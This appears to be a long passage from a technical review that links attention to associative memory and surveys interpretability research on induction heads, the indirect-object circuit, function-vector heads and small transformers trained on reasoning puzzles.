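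The first term curves upwards everywhere and the second, with its minus sign, never does. A standard method for such a sum replaces the second term by its tangent at the current state and then finds the minimum. The slope of the log term is X softmax(βXᵀξ), the average of the stored patterns weighted by how well each one matches. The slope of ½ξᵀξ is ξ itself. At the minimum the two slopes are equal, so the new state is

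ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The tangent never lies below the curve it replaces, so this step cannot raise the energy.

This rule becomes attention when the query is the state and the keys are the stored patterns. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) sets β to 1/√d, the transformer's scaling factor. Multiplying the result by a value matrix, as *Modern Hopfield Networks and Attention for Immune Repertoire Classification* (2020) describes, gives softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V for many queries at once.

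The correspondence is weakest at the last step, so the derivation explains how a head finds a match better than it explains what the head copies. A Hopfield network returns the pattern it has stored, so in this derivation the values have to be computed from the keys. But in a transformer, a value can carry information its key lacks, as when the key "parent of Cy" leads to the value "Bob". Poggio similarly objects that the classical Hopfield network completes patterns and does not map one thing to another, and prefers to trace attention to Kohonen's matrix.

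It also shows what softmax adds to Kohonen's matrix. France's key overlaps by 1 with itself and by 0.6 with Peru's, so the matrix returned 0.6 of Lima for every 1 of Paris. Softmax with β = 10 gives Paris a weight of 0.98 and Lima 0.02. *Hopular* (2022), which applies these networks to tables of data, restates the underlying theorem that retrieval error shrinks exponentially as a pattern's separation from the nearest other pattern grows. Here the separation is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the ratio of Lima's weight to Paris's is e^(−10 × 0.4), or about 0.018.

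The drawback of softmax is that it has to compare the query with every key separately, so the network can't add all its pairs into one matrix and discard the originals. Ramsauer and colleagues report that the number of storable patterns grows exponentially with the dimension, but this refers to how many patterns the network can tell apart, not to compression. The network still has to keep the full list, just as a transformer keeps a key and a value for every token of the prompt.

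Some heads also don't retrieve a single item. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first layer mostly average over all tokens, while those in higher layers tend to average over a subset. A head that averages over a few dozen tokens may be useful, but it isn't looking up a specific fact.

### Associations in the weights

Training can also store pairs in the weight matrices. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, prove that if the input and output vectors stay fixed, gradient descent on a single matrix adds a weighted sum of their outer products to the matrix's starting value. Interference stays small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Their overlaps are around 1/√d, or 0.09 for the 128 dimensions used in most of the paper's experiments.

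To see such memories form, Bietti and colleagues generated text from the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare, but gave a few trigger characters in each sequence a fixed successor that changed from one sequence to the next. A network can learn the ordinary pairs during training, but it has to get each trigger's successor from the sequence itself. From the second occurrence of a trigger onwards, a two-layer transformer predicted the successor more than 99% of the time when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer was right about 55% of the time. The two-layer transformer had learned an induction head, a mechanism in which two heads together find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

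Bietti and colleagues then expressed this mechanism as three outer-product memories. The first links each position to the one before it, so that a head can copy the previous character forward. The second links a trigger to the altered copy of itself that the first head wrote, and the third links the character that the second head retrieves to a higher score for that character in the output. To check whether training builds these memories, they froze the other attention matrices and all the embeddings at random values, then tested whether each trained matrix scored the right partner highest for each pair. The output memory formed first, while attention was still spread almost evenly, and the two attention memories followed. In a simplified setting, three gradient steps in that order are provably enough to build the memories.

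This is good evidence for the weak associationist view, since ordinary training produced a chain of look-ups from stored pairs alone. The network was tiny, however, and freezing parts of it made the result easier to interpret by ruling out other solutions. *Birth of a Transformer* also describes how the fuller model balances information from the context against stored knowledge, and *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) notes an oddity of that construction. The feed-forward layer stores logarithms of probabilities, which are never positive, so general knowledge can only lower a character's score.

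Bietti and colleagues also identify a limit that matters for relations. Because a matrix acts linearly, its output for the sum of the "Bob" and "mother" vectors is the sum of its outputs for each. Producing an output specific to the combination requires a non-linear step, such as a feed-forward layer.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, found a way for attention to recall facts without a feed-forward layer. "France" raises the score of every answer about France, such as Paris and the French president, and "capital" raises the score of every capital. Paris scores highest because it is the only answer raised by both. This works if no two relations share an answer, which is true of capitals and presidents but not of family relations. Suppose Ann is Bob's mother, Eve is his employer, and Eve is also Cy's mother. "Bob" and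 "mother" each raise the scores of both Ann and Eve, so the two tie and the memory can't identify Bob's mother. The version with a feed-forward layer avoids the tie because it stores each combination of subject and relation separately.

### How much a memory can hold

A d × d matrix contains d² numbers. If the keys are at right angles to one another, and so are the values, it can store only d pairs. Nichani and colleagues prove that with random vectors it can store about d² pairs, apart from logarithmic factors, provided that each key has a different value and retrieval counts as correct whenever the right value scores highest. In the capitals example, adding the fourth pair made three of the four answers inexact but did not change which value scored highest for any key, which shows why the second condition helps.

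The logarithmic factors are substantial. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) restates the condition as d² being much larger than n(log n)⁴, where n is the number of pairs. When d and n are both 1,000, d² is one million and n(log n)⁴ is 2.3 million, so the proof doesn't apply at that size. Trained matrices did better, needing parameters only in proportion to n log n. No other scheme could do much better, because storing n independent facts with M possible answers each takes at least n log M bits.

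Nichani and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on invented facts, with the subject and relation hidden among noise tokens. The number of facts a model could recall with 99% accuracy rose in proportion to its number of parameters, and attention and feed-forward parameters could, within limits, substitute for each other. Partway through training, the models went through what the paper calls a hallucination stage, when they had learned to identify the relation in a question but not the subject. Asked for the capital of France, such a model would name the capital of a random country.

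These results concern single look-ups. They make it plausible that a large model could store its factual knowledge as associations, but they don't show that it can use one fact to find the next.

### Attention as conditioning

Qiao (2025), in *Understanding Transformers through the Lens of Pavlovian Conditioning*, applies the same mathematics to the prompt and then considers chains of associations. In Pavlov's experiments, dogs heard a bell before they got food and later salivated at the bell alone. Qiao matches the bell to a key, the food to a value, and a later test sound to a query. A sound that resembles the bell produces a weaker response, just as a query that partly matches a key retrieves part of its value.

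The match is exact for linear attention, a variant that leaves out softmax. Its output for a query q, before a normalisation step, is

qS, where S = Σ kⱼᵀvⱼ

The vectors here are rows, so S is the transpose of Kohonen's matrix. The network builds S anew from each prompt, using a rule similar to Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together.

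Since S has a fixed size, it fills up. Qiao's theorem treats the overlaps between keys as noise and limits the number of pairs to

n < 1 + d_k/γ

on average, where d_k is the length of a key and γ is the signal-to-noise ratio that retrieval needs. With keys of 128 numbers and a ratio of 10, that is 13 pairs. A stricter version, which has to hold with high probability, is n < √(εδd_k), where ε is the acceptable chance of failure and δ the acceptable noise. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, it allows 2 pairs.

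Standard transformers pick single facts out of prompts with thousands of tokens, so these limits can't apply to them. The difference is due to softmax, as in the France and Peru example. Qiao names the gap between linear and softmax attention as the work's most significant limitation. The theorem is also stricter than the one Nichani and colleagues prove, because it requires a clean copy of the value, not just the highest score.

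For chains of associations, Qiao uses second-order conditioning. An animal that has learned to connect a light with a bell and the bell with food may respond to the light, even if the light never came with food. A second layer of attention could work similarly, going from A to B and from B to C. Qiao derives an upper bound on the error rate proportional to Ln^H/d_k^H, for L layers with H heads each, n tokens and keys of d_k dimensions, and concludes that extra heads make a network far more reliable. This follows only if n is smaller than d_k. With 1,000 tokens and 128-dimensional keys, each extra head makes the bound almost eight times larger.

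A more basic problem is that conditioning links two things without encoding how they are related. If A is left of B and B is left of C, then A is left of C, but if A is the mother of B and B is the mother of C, then A is C's grandmother. A conditioned chain would run from A to C in both cases. Qiao's own example runs from animal to mammal to dog, which is a natural train of thought but not an inference, since most mammals aren't dogs. An attention head can do better if its keys encode the relation as well as the person, as in the family example, but its success then depends on the relation in the key, which the comparison with Pavlov's dogs does little to explain.

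### Poggio's Associative Turing Machine

Poggio draws the boldest conclusions from this mathematics, though they seem at first to contradict his earlier memo for MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines* (2021). There he compared deep networks to large look-up tables and judged such memories "not powerful enough" for language or logic. He suggested that evolution might have got beyond them through recurrence, which feeds a system's output back into it, and hidden states, which keep track of its progress.

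By January 2026, Poggio was calling associative memory the foundation of intelligence. The memo describes a transformer layer as two such memories in a row. For attention, the argument rests on an identity. If a query q and a key k both have length 1, then |q − k|² = 2 − 2q·k, so

exp(q·k/σ²) = e^(1/σ²) · exp(−|q − k|²/2σ²)

When all keys have the same norm, a key's relative weight in softmax attention depends only on its distance from the query. Attention then averages the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys are closer to the query. Statisticians used this method, called kernel regression, long before transformers. The feed-forward layer does something similar with keys and values learned in training.

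Poggio reports an experiment that replaced both parts of a small image-recognition transformer with distance-based memories of this kind. Accuracy fell from 75.6% to 75.1% on CIFAR-10, from 49.9% to 48.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 32.0% to 31.1% on Tiny ImageNet. These small drops support the claim about what the parts do. But a look-up table should do well at sorting small pictures into categories, so the result is not evidence about language or logic.

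*Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?* (Poggio and Buchet, 2026) describes, for a general audience, the Associative Turing Machine, which restores the missing ingredients. The machine has a state and a memory, and it repeats two steps. First, it turns its state into a query and reads the closest matches from memory. Then it combines what it read with the old state to produce a new one.

A small program shows how associations can amount to a computation. To find out whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, store four pairs:

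| State and next digit (key) | New state (value) |
|---|---|
| even, 0 | even |
| even, 1 | odd |
| odd, 0 | odd |
| odd, 1 | even |

Starting from "even", the string 1101 takes the machine to "odd", "even", "even" and "odd". The final state is correct because the string has three 1s. Each step is a single look-up, and the same four associations work for a string of any length. A Turing machine also needs somewhere to write, but its rules form the same kind of table.

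Poggio's two statements are therefore consistent. In 2021 he called a bare memory too weak, and the 2026 machine adds a loop and a state. Associationists can point out that every entry in the table is an association. Critics can reply that the table works only because "odd" and "even" stay fully distinct, and because the loop applies the same table to each new input. Those are features of a symbol system, so the machine supports the intermediate position better than it supports either extreme.

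Poggio and Buchet go further and write that the transformer "is not just simulating this process; it is this process". In their account, attention reads, the feed-forward layer updates, and gradient descent writes the program. The match is looser than that, because their machine repeats its cycle forever, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers in each forward pass, usually with different weights in each layer. They also place the program both in attention's keys and values and in the trained weights, but attention computes its keys and values from the prompt, so the associations that stay the same from prompt to prompt are in the weight matrices.

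They also refer to a proof that attention-based networks can solve any problem an ordinary computer can. Poggio's *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) has a chapter on the proof. The book is a draft written with the language models Gemini and ChatGPT, and it carries a warning that it contains errors. Its table of contents lists a more cautious section that describes the transformer as a "read-only" version of the machine.

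### What universality proves

*Attention is Turing-Complete*, published by Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic in 2021, gives an earlier proof that does not depend on that draft. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine one step at a time. At each step, it outputs the machine's state, the symbol the machine wrote on its tape and the direction it moved.

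The tape exists only as this history of moves and written symbols. The network averages all the machine's past moves to compute its current position. It then finds the last time the machine was at that position and copies the symbol written there. The feed-forward layers apply the machine's rules. Finding the symbol is an associative look-up, with the position as the key.

The proof needs some generous assumptions. Attention must put all its weight on the best match, rather than blending matches as softmax does. The network must calculate with exact fractions of any length, because after a million steps, neighbouring values of the average move can differ by only a millionth. With any fixed precision, different positions eventually round to the same number and the network is no longer universal. The network must also be able to produce as many outputs as the computation takes. Real models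 have limited precision and context, and they can't add steps within a single forward pass.

Even with those assumptions granted, the theorem shows only that for every program, some setting of the weights runs it. It doesn't show that training on text would find that setting. Training can find the weights for simple memories. One step of gradient descent, on a suitable measure of error, produces the matrix that stores Nichani and colleagues' d² pairs. But Pérez and colleagues chose their weights by hand, and their proof gives no training procedure that would find them. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet doubt that gradient descent is good at finding programs of this sort.

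The universality theorem doesn't settle which of the two views is right, since even Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine. It refutes only the claim that attention can't follow a rule even in principle.

### Facts stored as a map

In the capacity theorems, the vectors for France or Bob are arbitrary labels. Bietti and colleagues froze them at random values, and Nichani and colleagues drew them at random. Real models learn these vectors, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) finds that learning them changes how models store facts.

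A network might learn a line of descent from Ann to Bob to Cy to Dee from training examples that mention only neighbouring pairs. An associative store with random labels would contain three links, so connecting Ann to Dee would take three look-ups. A geometric store could instead give the four people the positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 along some direction. Ann and Dee would then be three apart, although no training example mentioned them together. The network could also find Cy's grandparent in one step, by subtracting 2 from Cy's position, instead of using two look-ups.

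The 2025 paper reports that sequence models arrange facts geometrically even when the task is pure memorisation and the data have no statistical redundancy to exploit. This happens even when the network could learn an associative solution that is easier to find and just as compact, so the usual explanation, that the geometric solution is simpler or easier to learn, does not account for it. The paper leaves the cause open.

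This finding counts against the strong associationist view that models reason only by chaining look-ups. If the learned vectors already encode how distant items are related, a model can answer a two-hop question without making two hops, so a correct answer is even weaker evidence of a chain than it seemed. The finding does much less to support the discrete-structure view, because a map of one family has no variables and no place for someone who first appears in the prompt. An associationist could also widen the theory to include similarity between items, as many of the older associationists did, but would then have to give up the claim that the links in a model are just the pairs it saw in training.

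## Induction heads and the first circuits in language models

Transformers regularly handle names that first appear in the prompt. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how very small transformers do this by training models with one or two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers, then analyzing their weights.

### Where to look and what to copy

An attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them produce the queries, keys and values, and a fourth, W_O, writes the result back into the residual stream. These matrices always act in pairs. Let xᵢ be the vector at the position that is reading and xⱼ the vector at an earlier position. Leaving out the scaling factor, the attention score is

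xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

and the information that the head copies from position j is

W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The QK circuit determines where a head looks, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there.

In a one-layer model, xᵢ and xⱼ are token vectors, apart from information about position, so each head amounts to two large tables. The QK table has a score for every pair of tokens. The OV table lists how reading a token changes the probability of every next token. Together they encode patterns such as "keep … in mind", where a head at "in" reads from "keep" and makes "mind" more likely. But reading "keep" has the same effect whichever token the head is at. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind.

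By the measure used in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did a significant amount of copying, meaning that when a head attended to a token, it raised the probability that the same token would come next. A one-layer model can copy a token only where its training makes that token a plausible continuation. It can't check what came next the last time the current word appeared.

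### Three ways to combine two heads

With a second layer, a head can use what an earlier head wrote. There are three ways to do this, and each could solve the grandmother problem, in which Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Cy's father:

- In query composition, the earlier head changes what the later head looks for. The earlier head finds Cy's father, Bob, and the later head forms the query "mother of Bob".
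- In key composition, the earlier head changes what a position can match. If the text mentions Cy's father first, a head can copy "Cy's father" into the later sentence about Bob's mother. Ann's key then matches a search for the mother of Cy's father.
- In value composition, the earlier head changes what the later head copies. The earlier head has already copied "Ann" to Bob's position. The later head looks for Cy's father, finds Bob's position and copies "Ann" from there.

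Two heads linked by value composition behave like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If the first head attends from Bob to Ann with a weight of 0.8, and the second attends from the question to Bob with a weight of 0.9, the virtual head carries information from Ann to the question with a weight of 0.72. Two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

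Each pair of heads in different layers can form a virtual head, so GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 ordinary heads but 9,504 possible virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads matter in large models, but removing their contribution from a two-layer model had only a small effect. Query and key composition can't be reduced to virtual heads, because they change which positions the later head attends to.

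### An induction head, token by token

The two-layer models used composition mainly to build induction heads, which continue "A B … A" with "B". For example, the next word after "Vera Pike met Vera" should probably be "Pike", even if the name Vera Pike never occurred in training.

In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position reads from the position just before it and copies that token into a separate part of the residual stream. The position of "Pike" now contains both "Pike" and "comes after Vera". In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Vera" forms a query from that word and compares it with the "comes after" information at every position. If a match scores 5 and a mismatch scores 0, softmax gives these weights:

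| Token | Comes after | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | (nothing) | 0 | 0.007 |
| Pike | Vera | 5 | 0.980 |
| met | Pike | 0 | 0.007 |
| Vera | met | 0 | 0.007 |

The induction head attends almost entirely to "Pike", and its OV circuit raises the probability of "Pike" as the next word. The previous-token head has changed the induction head's key at that position, which is called key composition.

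The mechanism works for tokens that never occurred together in training because it doesn't store pairs. Write t for a token's vector. The score that position i gives to position j is then

tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁

which compares the current token with the token before position j. If W is close to the identity matrix, the score is large when the two tokens are the same and near zero otherwise, whichever tokens they are. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still found the right places. As with Marcus's perceptron, the rule may still fail for a token that never occurred in training at all.

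Describing the circuit as two heads is a simplification even in this small model. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a bug in their measure of composition and found that two of the induction heads also used a head that reads from the last several tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a different route in GPT-2, through query composition. In this route, an earlier head finds the previous "Vera" and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the token after that position.

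One layer is not enough because all its heads read the residual stream before any of them has written to it. The key for "Pike" can't yet include the fact that "Vera" came before it, so a query from the second "Vera" has nothing to match. Olsson and colleagues checked this explanation by giving the key that missing information. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key just before it:

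kⱼ′ = a kⱼ + (1 − a) kⱼ₋₁

where training sets a to a number between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change learned to make much better use of earlier text, and two-layer models learned it sooner than usual. The second layer therefore matters because it lets information about the previous token reach the key.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how induction heads form during training. For a simplified transformer and task, they proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and their experiments showed that only three of these account for the induction head. In this setup, the time an induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

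### How much induction heads explain

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in transformers of every size. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

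In models with more than one layer, the advantage in predicting later tokens over earlier ones rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, and then stayed there. An advantage of 0.4 nats, a unit of log-probability, makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable. Induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" before, a mistake one would expect from a mechanism that copies.

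When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this experiment on their large models, but in the 13-billion-parameter model they found heads that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in another language. Another worked on lines like "April frog: 0", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pairing. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads apply the same rule to tokens that are similar rather than identical.

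They graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also described the most serious alternative, which is that models may learn at that moment to compose heads in general, with induction heads being just the easiest result to detect. In a large model, other combinations of heads could then account for more of the improvement.

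### The indirect-object circuit

Later in 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, traced a longer circuit in GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model. In each test sentence, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases. The correct name's score was higher by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as likely as the other name.

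Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, working with previous-token heads, supply the same information by another route. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) read this information and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads. The name movers therefore attend to Mary instead of John and copy her name into the prediction. Negative name movers lower the score of the copied name, and backup name movers take over if researchers disable the main ones. The circuit uses key composition to build the induction heads, value composition to inform the S-inhibition heads and query composition to steer the name movers.

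To establish these connections, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the same sentences with three unrelated names. They made each replacement along a single route, for example only into the name movers' queries. This method, called path patching, separates a head's direct effect on another component from its effects through other heads.

The duplicate-token and induction heads mainly pass on where the repeated name is, not which name it is. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with output from sentences that gave a different position for John, the change had at least 88% of the effect of disrupting the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using output for different names at the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The information passed on resembles a pointer in a computer program, which stores the location of a piece of data instead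 of the data itself.

The circuit explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. When Wang and colleagues fixed every other head's output at an average, the circuit kept 87% of the score difference. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. The two did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets that made the scores differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original effect. The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward layers, although the model failed when Wang and colleagues removed all but the first of them.

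The rule is also narrower than it looks, because the circuit favours the name that appears only once, which in these sentences is always the recipient. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. Adding another mention of John did not make the model less accurate.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

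Copying can't complete the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because "Cairo" isn't in it. Function-vector heads can help with such tasks by producing a vector that represents the task, here naming a capital, which later parts of the network use to produce the answer. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then run the model on prompts whose example answers are shuffled, so the examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If the correct answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task.

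Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while sparing the top-scoring heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads affected accuracy on tasks with worked examples about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

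This contradicts Olsson and colleagues less than it seems to, because they used a different measure, a comparison of the 500th and 50th tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison also favours function-vector heads somewhat, since they selected those heads for their effect on tasks with worked examples, but selected induction heads for which tokens they attended to. They tested the heads on different tasks from the ones used for selection, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

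Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. No head changed in the opposite direction. They speculated that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

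Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether models need to copy well before they can learn other kinds of tasks from examples. They trained a billion-parameter model but left out of its training loss every token that an induction head could have copied, which was 31.7% of the text. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. By the end of training, however, it got 22.1% correct on 34 tasks that require new answers, compared with the ordinary model's 15.1%, when none of the examples contained the answer. Without that restriction, the ordinary model was slightly ahead, at 20.6% to 19.5%. Function-vector heads still formed, so they don't require a strong ability to copy. But weak induction heads formed too, so the experiment can't show that a model could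 do without induction altogether.

Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all of them reduced the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters also did much worse without them but stayed above chance.

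### One behaviour, many heads

The two-head diagram also understates how many heads a large model uses for copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. When the researchers added a dedicated copying component, the rest of the model developed only four induction heads, and the model copied better. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing just the strongest induction head clearly impaired copying in three small models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth did about as much damage or more.

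In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. After a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The researchers confirmed that earlier heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. But the heads that find "Sally" combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle information from these heads' keys, the model predicted common aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the heads, partly because other heads compensated.

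In preliminary work on an 18-layer model, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues broke down what attention does into many simple features (*Progress on Attention*). When they required each feature to use a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. A head may therefore be the wrong unit for describing what a large model does. This makes the circuits harder to draw, but it doesn't settle the dispute over reasoning, because several heads working together may still only be doing a look-up.

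### A general rule, or only copying

Induction heads are the best early evidence for the associationist view. Ordinary training produces two heads that each do something simple, and together they follow a rule that neither could follow alone. An induction head needs no new parts to handle names other than "Vera Pike", unlike Fodor and Pylyshyn's toy network, which needed new nodes for every new pair of items. Its rule depends on whether two tokens are the same, whatever they are, much like the pattern that Marcus's seven-month-olds recognised.

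Critics can reply that copying is the easiest possible rule, since the head only has to find an answer that is already in the prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, devised a test in which copying gives the wrong answer. The prompt defines made-up word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows "big one zud" as "zud-or-um" and asks for "big many wug", a new combination. The definitions give "wug-or-nak", but copying from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly favored the copied answer, eight strongly favored the correct one and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions.

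Yang and colleagues tried to suppress the copying in a small model by training the ten heads that most favoured the copied answer to ignore the misleading ending. The heads learned to ignore it, but the model still never wrote the correct word, so the ability to combine the definitions must come from somewhere else.

Associationists can say that "wug-or-nak" needs only two look-ups, one for each ending. But they have to explain why OLMo-2-7B, an open model, could retrieve each ending hundreds of billions of training tokens before it could reliably choose the right combination. They also can't yet identify the look-ups responsible, because no set of five heads accounted for most of the effect in any model that Yang and colleagues examined.

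The eight models that followed the definitions also pose a problem for critics, because nobody built symbols into them. If the models learned variables in training, critics need to identify those variables inside the network. The most promising candidates so far are heads that seem to apply the induction rule to abstract variables instead of words. Critics also need to say what a variable does that the pointers in GPT-2 small don't. Those pointers work for any name, but researchers have shown them working only in one narrow family of sentences.

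## Small transformers trained to reason

In a large language model, many heads share each job, and nobody knows in advance which procedure the network should have learned. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on artificial puzzles. They know a correct algorithm for each puzzle and can compare it step by step with the one the network learned. They also control the training data, so they can withhold cases that a network could solve by learning the rule but not by memorizing examples. These networks often have only one head per layer, so researchers can inspect every head.

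### Climbing a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a puzzle that resembles a family tree. The prompt lists the links of a tree with 16 nodes, then names a goal at the end of one branch, and finally the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal. Suppose Ann's children are Bob and Eve, Bob's are Cy and Flo, and Cy's is Dee. The path from Ann to Dee is Bob, Cy, Dee. The first step is the hardest because neither the link from Ann to Bob nor the link from Ann to Eve mentions Dee. Working backward from Dee is easier because everyone in the tree has only one parent.

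The model had six layers with one head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. In the first layer, the head copies each parent's name onto the child's token. It also copies the goal to the end of the prompt, where the later heads take over:

| Layer | What the head writes at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|
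| 1 | Dee, the goal |
| 2 | Cy, Dee's parent |
| 3 | Bob, Cy's parent |
| 4 | Ann, Bob's parent and the starting point |

Each head from the second layer on takes the name that the previous layer wrote, finds that person among the links and copies the parent's name. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. They closely resemble induction heads, except that they copy what came before the matching token instead of what came after it.

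Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with a method called causal scrubbing. If the third layer's head contributes only the goal's grandparent, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees in which the goal has the same grandparent, even if the trees otherwise differ. They made such swaps for every head, and the model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five links. This is unusually good evidence for a chain of look-ups because it shows that almost nothing in a head's output matters beyond the information the account assigns to it, whereas ordinary patching shows only that the head matters.

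The model's six layers can climb only five links, because the first is used for preparation. For longer paths, the model starts extra chains from other people in the tree, stores them at tokens that are no longer needed, such as commas, and then joins the pieces. When the researchers patched these tokens with contents from another tree, results didn't change for paths of up to four links, changed slightly for five-link paths and got clearly worse for longer ones. The last two layers also make a fallback guess without finding the path. They favour children who have children of their own, since a childless person can't be on the way to a distant goal.

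### When the facts are in the weights

In the tree puzzle, every fact is in the prompt, where every layer can read it. Facts learned in training are harder to chain. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts such as "Cy's father is Bob". The training data also included two-hop facts, such as "Cy's father's mother is Ann", built from 95% of the single facts. No two-hop fact in the training data used the other 2,000.

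After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly, but it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions drawn from 95% of the facts. With about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a late generalisation that researchers call grokking. On two-hop questions about the remaining 2,000 facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

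Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by patching internal states and counting how often the answer changed. In the fully trained model, the lower layers look up Cy's father and write "Bob" into the residual stream by layer 5. The upper layers then look up Bob's mother. "Bob" was there before the model generalised, but replacing it then had little effect on the answer. At that stage the model was probably recalling whole two-hop facts, and it learned to use the intermediate result only later.

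The network changed from memorising to composing because composing takes less storage. In this experiment there were about 274,000 two-hop facts, or 7.2 for each single fact they drew on. Memorising everything takes about 314,000 entries, while composing takes at most 80,000, because the network needs no more than two copies of each single fact. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the solution that needs less storage. A stronger penalty sped up the change, as did a higher proportion of two-hop facts. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more data in the same proportions made no such difference.

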